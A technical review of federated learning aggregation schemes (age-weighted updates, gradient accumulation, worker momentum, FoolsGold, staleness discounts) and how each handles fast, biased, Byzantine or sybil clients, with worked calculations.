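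$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\min\{R, 10\})^2\big] = \sum_{k=1}^{10} (2k-1)\,e^{-0.5(k-1)} \approx 9.96.$$

An ordinary client responds in 39.3% of rounds, so it contributes $0.393 \times 9.96 \approx 3.92$ per round on average. Together, the 70 ordinary clients contribute 274, while the 30 biased clients still contribute 30, or 9.9% of the total.

These shares divide one average total by another. Because the totals vary from round to round, averaging the share itself over rounds gives figures about a tenth higher under AWU, such as 11% instead of 10% in the last row. The result depends more on when the server reads the age. The calculation counts rounds since the last contribution. If the server instead reads the age at the end of a round, CAFe's definition gives even a constantly present client an age of two rounds, and the biased group's share in the last row becomes 22%. The paper does not specify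 when the server read the age in the experiment, or whether it measured age in rounds or in units of time, though the unit hardly changes the result.

A later theorem supports using weight shares to analyse MCU. Rahimi and Kalogerias (2025), in *Convergence of Agnostic Federated Averaging*, asked what a server minimises when it simply averages whoever turns up. Their answer is a sum of the clients' losses, each weighted by

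$$p_i = \sum_{\mathcal{A} \ni i} \frac{q(\mathcal{A})}{|\mathcal{A}|},$$

where $q(\mathcal{A})$ is the probability that exactly the clients in $\mathcal{A}$ respond. This is client $i$'s expected share of the average. They prove convergence to this objective for convex losses, without requiring the server to know any of the probabilities. The proof needs the set of respondents to be independent from round to round, and it does not extend directly to AWU, whose weights depend on past rounds.

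### Why plain averaging collapsed

Only the biased clients held zeros, so their share of the weight was also the digit 0's share in training. An even mix would give each digit 10%. With 5% biased clients, MCU came close to that by accident, giving 12% to the digit 0 and just under 10% to each of the others. With 15% biased clients, the digit 0 had four times the weight of any other digit, and with 30% it had about ten times. The final accuracy of 0.1 is what a model would score if it classified every image as 0.

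When the share of biased clients increased from 10% to 15%, their weight rose by nine percentage points and accuracy fell abruptly, by thirty percentage points. A classifier picks the digit with the highest score, so a moderate increase in the score for 0 can change many answers at once.

Raising $M$, which Liyanaarachchi and colleagues suggest for protection against fast clients, would have done little here. With 30 biased clients responding every time, an average round already has more than 57 respondents. At $M = 60$, about two thirds of rounds would fail, and in the others the biased group would still hold about 48% of the weight. A longer deadline would work better. At $T = 2$, ordinary clients respond in 86% of rounds and the biased group's weight drops to 33%, close to its 30% share of clients, but each round takes four times as long.

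### Why age weighting lost when biased clients were few

AWU scored nearly seven points lower than MCU with 5% biased clients and nearly three points lower with 10%. One likely reason is that AWU removed most of the influence of the only clients with examples of the digit 0, which the model needed to learn that digit. With 5% biased clients, the digit 0 had about 1% of the total weight. A model that never predicts 0 cannot score much above 0.9 on a test where the ten digits are about equally common.

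Age weighting also makes the average noisier, because a few returning clients dominate it. If all updates are equally noisy, a weighted average is as noisy as a plain average of

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_k Q(\Delta_k)\right)^2}{\sum_k Q(\Delta_k)^2}$$

clients. With 5% biased clients, MCU averages about 42 updates per round. AWU receives the same 42, but its average is as noisy as one of about ten, or roughly one client per digit. In about a third of rounds, at least one ordinary client returns after an absence of ten rounds or more. Such a client typically gets a fifth of the weight in that round, and all its examples show the same digit.

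The noise could also help explain AWU's lowest score, an accuracy of 0.668 with 30% biased clients, even though the digit 0 got almost exactly its fair 10% of the weight. MCU reached 0.812 when the biased clients held a similar 12%. AWU also had fewer ordinary clients to learn from, 70 against MCU's 95. A handful of copied zeros may also teach the model little about zeros in general, however much weight they get. Accuracy by digit would help separate these explanations, but the paper does not report it.

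The paper reports one accuracy per setting, without repeat runs or error bars. AWU's scores go up and down by one to three points between 5% and 20% biased clients, so small differences in the table may be chance. The gaps of 25 points or more at 15% biased clients and above are too large to plausibly be chance. The paper includes no run without biased clients, no run with the biased clients removed, and no comparison of the squared weight with other choices of $Q$. A gentler function might have lost less accuracy at 5% while still preventing the collapse at 30%.

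### More biased clients, or slower ones

The experiment stops at 30% biased clients. The table extends the same arithmetic to higher percentages and varies which clients are fast. It shows the biased group's share of the total weight, where "fast" clients respond in every round and "slow" clients respond in 39% of rounds.

| Biased clients | Ordinary clients | Rule | Weight at 30% biased | Weight at 50% biased | Weight at 80% biased |
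| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fast | Slow | MCU | 52% | 72% | 91% |
| Fast | Slow | AWU | 10% | 20% | 51% |
| Slow | Slow | Either | 30% | 50% | 80% |
| Slow | Fast | MCU | 14% | 28% | 61% |
| Slow | Fast | AWU | 63% | 80% | 94% |

With AWU, fast biased clients gain a majority of the weight only when they make up about 80% of clients, rather than 28%. But 80 biased clients leave only 20 ordinary ones to cover nine digits, or about two per digit. In any given round, there is a 37% chance that neither of a digit's two clients responds, and no weighting rule can supply the missing examples.

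If the biased clients respond as often as everyone else, AWU gives no protection. Every client then has the same distribution of ages, so by symmetry a group's average share of the weight equals its share of the clients, as under MCU. This holds for any function $Q$.

If the biased clients are the slow ones, AWU increases their influence. If they made up 30% of clients, they would hold 14% of the weight under MCU and 63% under AWU. FedAU, which aims to weight clients equally, would leave them near 30% whatever their speed. AWU's advantage over equal weighting in the CAFe experiment comes entirely from the assumption that the biased clients are fast.

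The biased clients in the test also never change their behaviour. They respond in every round, which under AWU gives them close to the least influence possible. A client that knew the rule could respond less often to gain more influence. All of them compute honest gradients on their own data. The paper concludes that AWU is more reliable with "biased or adversarial clients", but the experiment includes only biased ones.

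### Which clients are fast in practice

Evidence from real systems suggests that fast clients have less data, but gives little reason to expect that their data is bad. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* points out that closing a round early favours devices with fewer examples to process and those with better processors and connections. A model that ranks content might therefore learn too little from its heaviest users.

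*Papaya* (2021), which describes a production system for federated learning, measured this effect while training a language model on a population of nearly 100 million Android phones. In one version, the server invited 30% more phones than it needed and ignored the slowest, which often had the most training examples. Ignoring them worsened the model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error on text, from 68.4 to 73.0 across all clients and from 47.8 to 73.2 for the clients with the most data.

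Client speed can also correlate with income. *Learning from straggler clients in federated learning* (2024) argues that better inclusion of slow devices could help models represent poorer users, who tend to have older phones, and people with slow connections. In such settings, giving slow clients more weight is a reasonable way to correct under-representation, whether or not any client has bad data. But it can only help clients whose updates sometimes arrive, because a phone that misses every deadline has no influence, however large its age grows.

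AWU's weights would also have almost no effect in a system of that size. In the CAFe experiment, the server invites all 100 clients to every round. The Google system that Bonawitz and colleagues describe picks a few hundred phones at random from up to tens of thousands that are available, and tells the others when to reconnect, so even a fast biased phone cannot report in every round. Google's keyboard model drew on 1.5 million users over 3,000 rounds, or roughly one contribution per user. Nearly every phone that returned would have been away for more than ten rounds and would get the maximum weight of 100, so AWU would be almost the same as plain averaging. The rule is better suited to small federations, such as a group of hospitals, in which the same clients take part repeatedly.

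### Work since 2024

No one appears to have published a replication of the CAFe table. The closest independent evidence comes from Wang and colleagues. Their age-weighted FedSGD improved training on skewed data, but they did not test it against clients that were both fast and biased.

Sennur Ulukus, who co-wrote CAFe, has since used age for another purpose. In *rAge-k* (Mortaheb, Kaswan and Ulukus, 2024), the server records how recently it received an update for each parameter of the model, and uses this age to choose which parameters to request from each client. This reduces the amount of data that clients upload. The server also uses the records to group clients with similar data, so that clients in the same group need not all send the same parameters. A parameter's age does not affect how much a client's update counts.

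*Dynamic Participation in Federated Learning* (2025) puts age into the averaging weights but treats a long absence as a drawback. Its server stores knowledge from idle clients and keeps using it, with an age weight set by decay coefficients. This does not conflict with AWU, which gives extra weight only to fresh updates.

The same method has a second weight that bears more directly on the copied zeros. For client $i$ it is

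$$dw_i = \sum_{j=1}^{K} \frac{n_{i,j}}{N_j},$$

where $K$ is the number of classes, $n_{i,j}$ is the number of examples of class $j$ that the client holds, and $N_j$ is the total number of examples of that class. Each class contributes exactly 1 to the sum over all clients. In the CAFe experiment, the biased clients would together have a data weight of 1 out of 10, whether there were five of them or eighty. Unlike AWU, this weight would not depend on the biased clients being fast. It would still treat copied images as if they were new examples, and the server would have to know how many examples of each class every client holds.

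## Accumulating gradients across failed rounds

The age-weighted update uses weights to limit the influence of fast clients. Raising the minimum number of respondents $M$ instead makes more rounds fail, and MCU wastes the gradients from those rounds. Liyanaarachchi and colleagues proposed the aggregated gradient update (AGU) to keep those gradients.

### How clients keep their work

Under AGU, a client that responds in a failed round does not start again from the server's model. It continues from its own local model and adds each new gradient to those it already has. When at least $M$ clients respond in the same round, the server applies

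$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \frac{\eta_t}{|S_t|}\sum_{k \in S_t} \bar g_k, \qquad \bar g_k = \sum_{j=0}^{r_k-1} g_k\big(w_k^{(j)}\big),$$

where $S_t$ is the set of clients that respond in the successful round, $r_k$ is the number of times client $k$ has responded since the last success, and $w_k^{(j)}$ is its local model after $j$ steps. All clients then return to the server's model and start accumulating afresh. In effect this is federated averaging in which the number of local steps depends on how many rounds fail.

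Suppose there are four clients, $M = 3$, and the model is a single number that starts at 0. Every client's data fit the value 10, and each local step moves the model a tenth of the remaining distance to 10.

| Round | Clients that respond in time | Result | A's local model | B's | C's | D's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A, B | Fails | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | A, D | Fails | 1.9 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
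| 3 | A, B, C | Succeeds | 2.71 | 1.9 | 1 | 1 |

The server averages the changes from A, B and C and moves the model to 1.87. Under MCU, all three would have started round 3 from 0, and the model would have moved only to 1. D's step is lost under either rule, because D did not respond in the successful round.

### Accuracy when most rounds fail

The AGU experiment used handwritten digits, 100 equally fast clients and a deadline of $T = 0.3$. Each client held a random number of digit classes and a random number of examples of each class. A client meets this deadline with probability $1 - e^{-0.3} \approx 0.259$, so about 26 clients respond per round on average, and every $M$ tested was above that average.

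The accuracies below are from the paper and were measured after 1,000 rounds. The other columns are calculated from the binomial distribution of the number of respondents. "Gradients used" is the share of gradients computed by the deadline that end up in the model.

| $M$ | Rounds that succeed | MCU accuracy | AGU accuracy | Gradients used, MCU | Gradients used, AGU | Steps per AGU update |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
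| 27 | 44% | 0.938 | 0.932 | 51% | 65% | 1.3 |
| 29 | 27% | 0.926 | 0.917 | 33% | 54% | 1.6 |
| 31 | 15% | 0.892 | 0.915 | 19% | 46% | 2.4 |
| 33 | 7% | 0.851 | 0.902 | 9% | 41% | 4.4 |
| 35 | 2.8% | 0.785 | 0.884 | 4% | 39% | 10 |

At $M = 35$, the server changes the model only about 28 times in 1,000 rounds. Under MCU, each change is a single averaged gradient step, and 96% of the gradients are wasted. Under AGU, a typical respondent contributes about ten steps, and accuracy is ten percentage points higher. At $M = 27$, AGU has little work to recover and does slightly worse than MCU. This pattern is consistent with AGU's gain coming from recovered work.

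The recovered steps seem to help less than fresh ones. At $M = 35$, AGU applied about 28 updates of ten steps each, or 280 steps in sequence, and reached 0.884. MCU took about 274 single steps at $M = 29$ and reached 0.926. One likely reason is that local models drift towards their own clients' data during a long run of failures, as they do in federated averaging with many local steps.

The learning rates are another possible reason. Liyanaarachchi and colleagues used a decaying rate for MCU and a fixed one for AGU, because each rule worked better that way. That is reasonable for comparing the two rules at their best, but it means the columns differ in learning rate as well as in accumulation. In the paper's convergence proof for MCU, the rate falls with every round, including failed ones. If the simulation used the same schedule, MCU at $M = 35$ made many of its few updates with a rate that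 had already shrunk, which would exaggerate the benefit of accumulation.

The table has no run with $M = 1$, where practically every round would succeed and there would be nothing to accumulate. MCU has the highest accuracy in the table, at the smallest $M$ tested. AGU therefore makes a large $M$ less harmful, but the experiment gives no reason to choose one.

### How the speed advantage returns

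A large $M$ is meant to protect against fast clients with bad data, but the AGU experiment had no such clients. The paper therefore has no experimental support for its conclusion that AGU, like its other scheme, is more reliable with biased or adversarial clients.

One reason to doubt this is that AGU adds together the steps a client takes across failed rounds, so a client that responds in every failed round contributes more steps than one that responds occasionally. In the four-client example, A is one of three respondents in the successful round, but it supplies 2.71 of the 5.61 units of movement, or 48%, compared with a third under MCU.

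More generally, suppose $F$ failed rounds precede each success. A client that always responds contributes $1 + F$ steps. A client that responds with probability $p$ is present for the successful round with probability $p$, and by then has taken $1 + pF$ steps on average. Its influence relative to the constant client is therefore

$$\frac{p\,(1 + pF)}{1 + F}.$$

A client that responds with probability $p$ has relative influence $p$ when no rounds fail, and this falls towards $p^2$ as failures become more common. For a client that responds 26% of the time, relative influence falls from 26% towards about 7%, so AGU can give fast clients a larger advantage than plain averaging does.

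The effect is large in a population like the one in the AWU experiment, with 30 biased clients that always respond and 70 ordinary ones. At $T = 0.3$ and $M = 1$, the biased group would hold 62% of the weight. Raising $M$ to 54 would reduce that share to 54% under MCU, but only about 7% of rounds would succeed. Under AGU at the same $M$, each biased client would accumulate about 13 steps per successful round and each ordinary respondent about four, so the biased group would contribute roughly 80% of the steps in the average.

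Step counts overstate the problem if failures last so long that local models stop changing, because later steps are then small. A server could also count the clients that responded only in failed rounds, which the formula leaves out. The relative influence would then be $p$, the same as with $M = 1$, so a large $M$ would still give no protection. Dividing each accumulated gradient by its number of steps would be a better remedy. It would give respondents equal weight but lose some of the recovered progress. The paper does not test this.

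In *Weight for Robustness*, Dahan and Levy (2025) encountered the same problem in asynchronous training, where faster workers contribute more updates. Their guarantees therefore assume a limit on the fraction of updates that come from Byzantine workers, rather than on the fraction of Byzantine workers.

### Worker momentum

A client's past gradients can also help a server resist attackers. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) describes a weakness in robust aggregators such as medians. These rules limit the harm in any one round, but an attacker can shift its gradients slightly in the same direction for thousands of rounds, with each shift indistinguishable from ordinary gradient noise. The shifts add up over time, while the noise in honest clients' gradients averages out.

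They proved that forgetting the past makes this unavoidable in the worst case. Their theorem covers any method whose result stays the same if someone shuffles the clients' identities in every round, which includes every rule that looks only at the current round. With enough workers, for any such method there is a problem on which its expected loss stays above the optimum by an amount of order

$$\frac{\delta\sigma^2}{\mu},$$

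where $\delta$ is the fraction of Byzantine workers, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the gradient noise and $\mu$ is the curvature of the loss. More rounds do not remove this error. As *Byzantine-Robust Muon* (2026) points out, the theorem does not mean that every memoryless method fails on every problem.

Their remedy is worker momentum. Each worker sends a running average of its gradients instead of the latest one:

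$$m_{t,k} = (1-\beta)\,g_k(w_{t-1}) + \beta\,m_{t-1,k}.$$

The server combines these momentum averages with a robust aggregator. With $\beta = 0.99$, each average covers roughly the last 100 gradients. Suppose that honest gradients vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the attackers always send 0.5. In a single round, 0.5 does not stand out. After averaging, the honest values have a standard deviation of about 0.07, so 0.5 is about seven standard deviations away and the aggregator can easily limit its effect. Because momentum is an average, a client with a longer record does not gain a larger update, as it can with AGU's accumulated gradient, which is a sum.

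Karimireddy and colleagues proved that momentum works with any aggregator whose error stays in proportion to the fraction of bad workers and the spread of the good ones. After $T$ rounds with $n$ workers, the average squared gradient is at most of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{T}\left(\frac{1}{n} + \delta\right)},$$

which goes to zero as training continues. Adding workers shrinks the first term in the brackets but not the second.

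They also proposed centred clipping, an aggregator that uses history. The server takes its previous result as a reference point, pulls any worker's vector that lies more than a set distance from it back to that distance, and then averages the vectors. This limits how far a worker can move the result, however extreme its vector.

In their main tests, 25 workers trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10. Five workers were Byzantine in three of the four attacks, and eleven were in the other. Momentum generally improved all five aggregators they tried, especially against attacks that build up over many rounds. Centred clipping did best in almost every case, and against those attacks it nearly matched the accuracy of training without attackers. But Özfatura, Özfatura and colleagues (2022), in *Byzantines can also Learn from History*, designed an attack that also uses history, and it lowered the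 accuracy of centred clipping and other robust rules by up to 33%.

### Skewed data and absent workers

The guarantees for worker momentum assume that all workers draw from the same data and that the set of bad workers never changes. Federated learning usually violates the first assumption. Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, worked out what happens then. In a simplified form of their result, the error that remains after long training is proportional to

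$$\kappa\,(\sigma^2 + G^2) \ \text{ without momentum}, \qquad \kappa\,G^2 \ \text{ with momentum}.$$

$G^2$ measures how much honest clients' gradients differ because their data differ, and $\kappa$ measures the weakness of the aggregator. With $b$ bad clients out of $n$, no aggregator can have a $\kappa$ below $b/(n-2b)$. This lower bound is 1/3 for five bad clients out of 25, and 11/3 for eleven.

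Momentum removes the error caused by noise but not the error caused by skew, because averaging over time cancels only what changes from round to round, and a client's skew is the same in every round. An attacker can still hide among honest clients whose data differ permanently. Ruan and colleagues proved that the remaining error is unavoidable for this kind of method.

Absent clients cause a separate problem, because Byzantine clients can be a majority in a particular round even if they are few overall. No aggregator that uses only that round's updates can then distinguish the honest side from the Byzantine one. With 100 clients, 20 of them Byzantine, and ten chosen at random in each round, a Byzantine majority occurs about once in 250 rounds.

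Otsuka, Takezawa and Yamada (2025), in *Delayed Momentum Aggregation*, solve this by storing every client's latest momentum on the server. In each round, the robust aggregator receives fresh momentum from the clients that took part and stored momentum from the rest, so the Byzantine share of its inputs always equals the Byzantine share of all clients. The server multiplies a stored vector by $1 - \alpha p$ for each round the client misses, where $p$ is the participation rate and $\alpha$ is the weight of a new gradient. If both are 0.1, a vector keeps about 90% of its size after ten missed rounds.

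On CIFAR-10, with 20% Byzantine clients and 10% participation, this method had the best accuracy, while existing methods failed. However, the server has to store one vector per client, and it has to see each client's momentum separately, which rules out ordinary secure aggregation.

### FoolsGold

Worker momentum helps an aggregator find clients that differ from the majority, while FoolsGold looks for clients that are too similar to each other. *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh, 2018) proposes FoolsGold as a defence against sybils, fake clients controlled by a single attacker. Sybils can easily outnumber honest clients, so a defence that relies on an honest majority fails against them.

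In one experiment, two sybils were enough for an attack to succeed almost every time. Ten honest clients each held images of a different digit, and each sybil held images of the digit 1 labelled as 7. With one sybil, the trained model classified 35.9% of 1s as 7s. With two, the share rose to 96.2%, because the sybils outweighed the only honest client with correctly labelled 1s. Accuracy on the other digits barely changed.

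For each client $i$, FoolsGold adds up all past updates into one vector $H_i$ and compares the vectors' directions:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{H_i \cdot H_j}{\lVert H_i \rVert\,\lVert H_j \rVert}.$$

This cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Updates with the same goal can look different in any one round because of noise, but their sums converge on a common direction. The server turns the similarities into a multiplier for each client's update:

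1. If client $i$ resembles client $j$, but $j$ resembles some other client even more, the server reduces $s_{ij}$ when it scores $i$. This step, called pardoning, protects honest clients that happen to resemble a sybil.
2. Each client's multiplier is 1 minus its highest remaining similarity.
3. The server rescales the multipliers so that the largest is 1, then applies a logit function that pushes low values to 0 and high values to 1.

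Suppose two sybils have a similarity of 0.95 to each other, and an honest client has a similarity of 0.4 to both. Pardoning reduces the honest client's score to $0.4 \times 0.4/0.95 \approx 0.17$. The sybils' multipliers start at 0.05 and end at 0, while the honest client's starts at 0.83 and ends at 1.

Fung and colleagues found that this prevented most of the attacks they tried while keeping accuracy high. The attack failed even in the most extreme test, where 990 sybils joined ten honest clients. No rule that gives every client one vote could have stopped it, because the sybils would hold 99% of the votes. FoolsGold did worst against a single attacker, which has no other attacker to resemble. In one single-attacker test on network-intrusion data, it wrongly penalised an honest client for resembling the attacker.

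The main experiments compared only the current round's updates, so these headline results don't depend on history. The researchers tested the summed updates separately, with five sybils, partly poisoned data and one training example per step, which makes individual updates very noisy. In that test, the attack succeeded only when history was left out. History therefore helps when single rounds are too noisy to compare, but most of the protection comes from comparing clients with each other.

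Attackers that know how FoolsGold works can try to make their sybils look different from one another. Two sybils can add a random vector to one update and subtract it from the other, which changes the updates' directions but not their total. FoolsGold can counter this by comparing only the parameters that matter most to the model's predictions. An attacker can also calculate how similar its sybils' updates are and send poisoned updates only when the similarity is low. This can defeat FoolsGold, but at the strictest threshold the researchers discuss, it takes at least ten sybils for every honest client that opposes the attack. *The Limitations of Federated Learning in Sybil Settings*, a later paper by the same researchers, lists such coordinated attacks among those that FoolsGold does not handle well.

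FoolsGold also needs synchronous rounds and a server that can see individual updates. *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (2023) confirmed on CIFAR-10 that FoolsGold resists sybils much better than FedAvg, but found that it scales poorly. The server has to compare every pair of clients, so 100 clients require 4,950 comparisons and 10,000 require about 50 million. It also has to store a vector as large as the model for each client.

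The harder problem with biased clients is that honest clients can also resemble one another. FoolsGold would probably detect the clients with copied zeros in the AWU experiment, because they all hold nearly the same data. But about ten ordinary clients shared each of the other digits, and their summed updates would also point in similar directions. In the tests by Fung and colleagues, no two honest clients specialised in the same class. Where many do, FoolsGold could suppress most of the ordinary clients along with the biased ones, and it would treat phone users who write in the same dialect much as it treats sybils.

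## Asynchronous training: whether older updates should count for more, and clients that slow down on purpose

Liyanaarachchi and colleagues designed the age-weighted update for synchronous rounds, in which no update is stale. In asynchronous training, a slow client's updates are rare, which is a reason to give them more weight, but also stale, which is a reason to give them less.

Suppose the model is a single number, and a slow client whose data fit the value 10 downloads it when its value is 0. The client trains its copy until it reaches 10 and uploads the change, +10. By then, faster clients with similar data have moved the model to 9. If the server weights the slow client's update by one fifth, the update adds 2 and moves the model to 11, past the target of 10. An update computed from the current model would have been +1, moving the model to 9.2.

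Chang and colleagues separate the two problems by splitting the error in the server's step into three parts:

$$u_t - \nabla F(w_t) = \underbrace{(u_t - \bar u_t)}_{\text{noise}} + \underbrace{(\bar u_t - \nabla F_{\text{stale}})}_{\text{bias}} + \underbrace{(\nabla F_{\text{stale}} - \nabla F(w_t))}_{\text{delay}}.$$

Here $u_t$ is the gradient estimate that the server uses, and $\bar u_t$ is its average over the random choice of training examples. $\nabla F(w_t)$ is the average of all clients' gradients at the current model, and $\nabla F_{\text{stale}}$ is the same average with each client's gradient taken at the model version it last trained on. The bias term appears when some clients count for more than others. The delay term remains even if all clients count equally, and it generally grows as delays get longer. Giving slow clients more weight reduces the bias, while giving old updates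 less weight limits the effect of outdated gradients but increases the bias.

Asynchronous systems differ in how steeply they discount old updates. *Papaya* describes a weight of $1/\sqrt{1+s}$ for an update that is $s$ versions old, so an update three versions old counts half as much as a fresh one. Its server also stops clients whose staleness exceeds a set maximum. *Resource-Efficient Federated Learning* (2021) lists several earlier rules. The steepest gives an update that is $\tau$ rounds late a weight of $e^{-(\tau+1)}$, so an update three rounds late has less than 2% of the weight of a fresh one.

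A discount can also be based on clock time. In *SyncFed*, Gül, Tziampazis and colleagues (2025) synchronise the clients' clocks with the server's and reduce an update's weight exponentially with the time since the client finished training. They reported better accuracy than plain averaging in a small test with three clients. The weight mostly reflects upload delay, because training time isn't counted. The client also supplies the timestamp, so a dishonest client could gain weight by sending a later one.

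### Weights proportional to γ to the power of age

Hu and colleagues put both sides of the disagreement into one formula. In their system, devices train at their own pace, and at fixed intervals the server collects updates from some of the devices that have finished. The weight of device $k$ is

$$w_k = \frac{n_k\,\gamma^{a_k}}{\sum_{i \in S_t} n_i\,\gamma^{a_i}},$$

where $n_k$ is its number of training examples and $a_k$ is the number of intervals since it last received a model. A value of $\gamma$ above 1 favours older updates, a value below 1 favours fresher ones, and $\gamma = 1$ ignores age.

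Hu, Chen and Larsson (2021), in *Device Scheduling and Update Aggregation Policies for Asynchronous Federated Learning*, compared $\gamma = 1.17$ with $\gamma = 0.85$ on handwritten digits. Up to 30 of the 100 devices could upload at each interval, and in the skewed version each device held examples of at most two digits. The slowest devices needed about four intervals to train, so their updates counted up to 1.9 times as much as fresh ones with $\gamma = 1.17$, and about half as much with $\gamma = 0.85$.

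The best combination was $\gamma = 0.85$ with devices chosen at random. Hu, Chen and Larsson add that $\gamma = 1.17$ sometimes did better with other data splits, especially when slow devices held data that no other device had, but they give no figures for those runs.

How they distributed the data probably explains the main result. A device's speed was unrelated to which digits it held, so the fast devices as a group held a good mix of all ten. Giving them extra influence hardly changed the mix of digits the model learned from, which left staleness as the main problem. Their description also suggests that they drew new training times in every interval. If so, no device stayed slow for long, and there was no lasting imbalance to correct by favouring older updates.

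In their longer paper, Hu and colleagues recommend dealing with label imbalance before weighting updates by age. The server first picks devices with good connections whose combined labels are balanced, then gives fresher updates from those devices more weight. To pick them, the server must know how many examples of each label every device holds. Weighting by age still helped with skewed data, but the gain was clearer when the server picked devices at random. Their convergence bound does not contain $\gamma$, so it gives no theoretical reason to prefer one value over another.

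### How steep the discount should be

*Discount Yourself* (Wang, Xiao and Anagnostopoulos, October 2026) derived an optimal discount for a network with no server, where each client keeps its own model and repeatedly averages it with its neighbours' models (called gossip). A phone that returns after an outage has no up-to-date global model to download, and the most outdated model available to it is usually its own (85% to 93% of returns in three records of real smartphone availability).

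Their derivation compares each model with the one that the network would have reached if every client had always been online. A model differs from this target for two reasons. It has a random deviation with variance $\sigma^2$, caused by the client's data and training noise, and it lacks the progress made since its last update. If the target moves by a random step with variance $\delta^2$ in each round, a model that is $\Delta$ rounds out of date has a mean squared error of

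$$\sigma^2(1 + \rho\Delta), \qquad \rho = \delta^2/\sigma^2.$$

The best way to average independent estimates is to weight each one by the inverse of its error, which here means a weight proportional to $1/(1+\rho\Delta)$. Wang, Xiao and Anagnostopoulos prove that this weighting is optimal when at most one model is behind the others. If several are behind, they have missed some of the same progress, so their errors are no longer independent.

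For example, let $\rho = 1$ and suppose a client returns after nine rounds away to four neighbours with current models. Plain averaging gives the client's own model 20% of the weight, and the error of the average is $0.56\sigma^2$. The optimal rule gives that model 2.4% and cuts the error to $0.24\sigma^2$. After 99 rounds away, the error would be $4.16\sigma^2$ with plain averaging but only $0.25\sigma^2$ with the optimal weights.

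This weight is optimal only for a single round of averaging. Further local training replaces a model's random deviation with a new one but does not restore the missing progress, which spreads to other clients in later rounds. The paper therefore recommends a steeper discount, $\gamma^\Delta$ with $\gamma$ between 0.2 and 0.5. This has the same form as Hu and colleagues' rule but reduces the weight of old models much more. A model four rounds behind keeps 52% of its weight at $\gamma = 0.85$ and 6% at $\gamma = 0.5$.

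The missing progress also makes age a poor measure of staleness. If a client averages its model with an outdated one and then trains, its age is 0, even though its model now lacks some of the network's progress. Wang, Xiao and Anagnostopoulos track the missing progress with an "effective lag", which rises by one for each round a client is offline. When clients average their models, they average their lags with the same weights.

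In tests with 100 clients, three image datasets and eight patterns of outages, a discount based on age raised mean accuracy by 2.4 percentage points over plain averaging, and one based on effective lag raised it by 3.5 points. The best rule, which dropped every model more than one round behind the freshest, raised it by 4.0 points.

These results are good evidence for discounting outdated models, but they do not settle how a server should weight slow clients. The derivation assumes that the models' random deviations are unrelated and average to zero. Under that assumption, a frequently absent client has no distinctive data for the network to lose, which removes the main reason to favour older updates. The derivation also assumes that clients are honest. If one client falsely reported a lag of 0 while all the others were more than one round behind, the best-performing rule would make its neighbours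 discard every model except that client's.

### Keeping every client's last update

A server can balance fast and slow clients without age weights by storing each client's latest gradient. ACE, a method that Chang and colleagues propose, averages the stored gradients from all $n$ clients and updates the model whenever a new gradient arrives. Each client has a weight of $1/n$ in every step, so the bias term in their equation is zero and only the noise and delay terms remain.

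A client cannot gain weight under ACE by changing its timing. However, a bad gradient keeps its $1/n$ share of every step until the client replaces it, so a Byzantine client could send one harmful gradient and then disappear. A variant called ACED limits staleness when delays are extreme, but loses some of the balance between clients.

Stored updates can also slow training down. *FedStale* (Rodio and Neglia, 2024) gives an example with two clients, one of which takes part 100 times as often as the other. If the server uses only fresh updates and weights them by $1/p_n$, the model drifts towards the frequent client's optimum and then jumps whenever the rare client appears. If the server fills the gaps with the rare client's last update, that client's influence is steadier, but the update was computed on an increasingly outdated model.

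FedStale mixes the two approaches using a parameter $\beta$, which runs from 0 (fresh updates only) to 1 (full use of stored updates). In the example, $\beta = 0.8$ converged faster than either extreme. According to the paper's analysis, stored updates are most useful when clients' data differ a lot and their participation rates differ little. The second condition does not hold in the systems where slow clients most need help.

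### Removing the reason to slow down

If slow clients get extra weight, fast clients have a reason to act slow. A hospital might do so to make the shared model fit its own patients as well as possible. *FedStaleWeight* treats the choice of weights as a game in which each client picks a speed, up to its maximum, to gain as much influence as possible.

In this game, client $i$ sends updates at rate $r_i$, so its share of all updates is $p_i = r_i/\sum_j r_j$. The server multiplies each of its updates by a weight $\alpha_i$, which gives the client an influence of $\alpha_i p_i$. With equal weights, influence rises with speed, so every client works as fast as it can but the slow ones count for little. If the weight rises faster than the client's share falls, slowing down pays. The boundary between these cases is

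$$\alpha_i = \frac{1}{n\,p_i},$$

where $n$ is the number of clients. Every client then has an influence of $1/n$ at any speed.

The server can calculate this weight from staleness. While client $i$ prepares one update, the server receives $\sum_j r_j/r_i$ updates on average, including the client's own. The server collects updates in a buffer and creates a new model version after every $b$ of them, so the expected staleness of the client's update is

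$$\mathbb{E}[\tau_i] = \frac{1}{b}\left(\sum_j \frac{r_j}{r_i} - 1\right) = \frac{1}{b}\left(\frac{1}{p_i} - 1\right).$$

Solving for $1/p_i$ gives the weight

$$\alpha_i = \frac{b\,\mathbb{E}[\tau_i] + 1}{n}.$$

In the experiment that accompanies the theory, ten fast clients took between 1 and 2 units of time per update, and five slow clients took between 8 and 12. The buffer held five updates. The formulas give these values for a single client of each type:

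| | Fast client | Slow client |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average time per update | 1.5 | 10 |
| Share of all updates | 9.3% | 1.4% |
| Expected staleness, in versions | 2.0 | 14.1 |
| Weight | 0.72 | 4.8 |
| Influence | 1/15 | 1/15 |

If one fast client slowed to 10 units of time per update, its share of updates would fall to 1.5% and its weight would rise to 4.4. Its influence would still be 1/15, because the higher weight would exactly offset the smaller share of updates.

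In practice, the server also rescales the weights in each buffer so that they sum to 1, so a fast client in this population loses influence by slowing down. A slow client can dominate the occasional buffer, but it can never contribute more than one full step at a time. If arrivals are modeled as random, a fast client has about 8% of the long-run influence, which falls to about 4% if it slows down. Rescaling also weakens the correction for clients that really are slow. Together, they would have 7% of the influence with equal weights and 33% with the exact correction, but they get only about 20% after rescaling.

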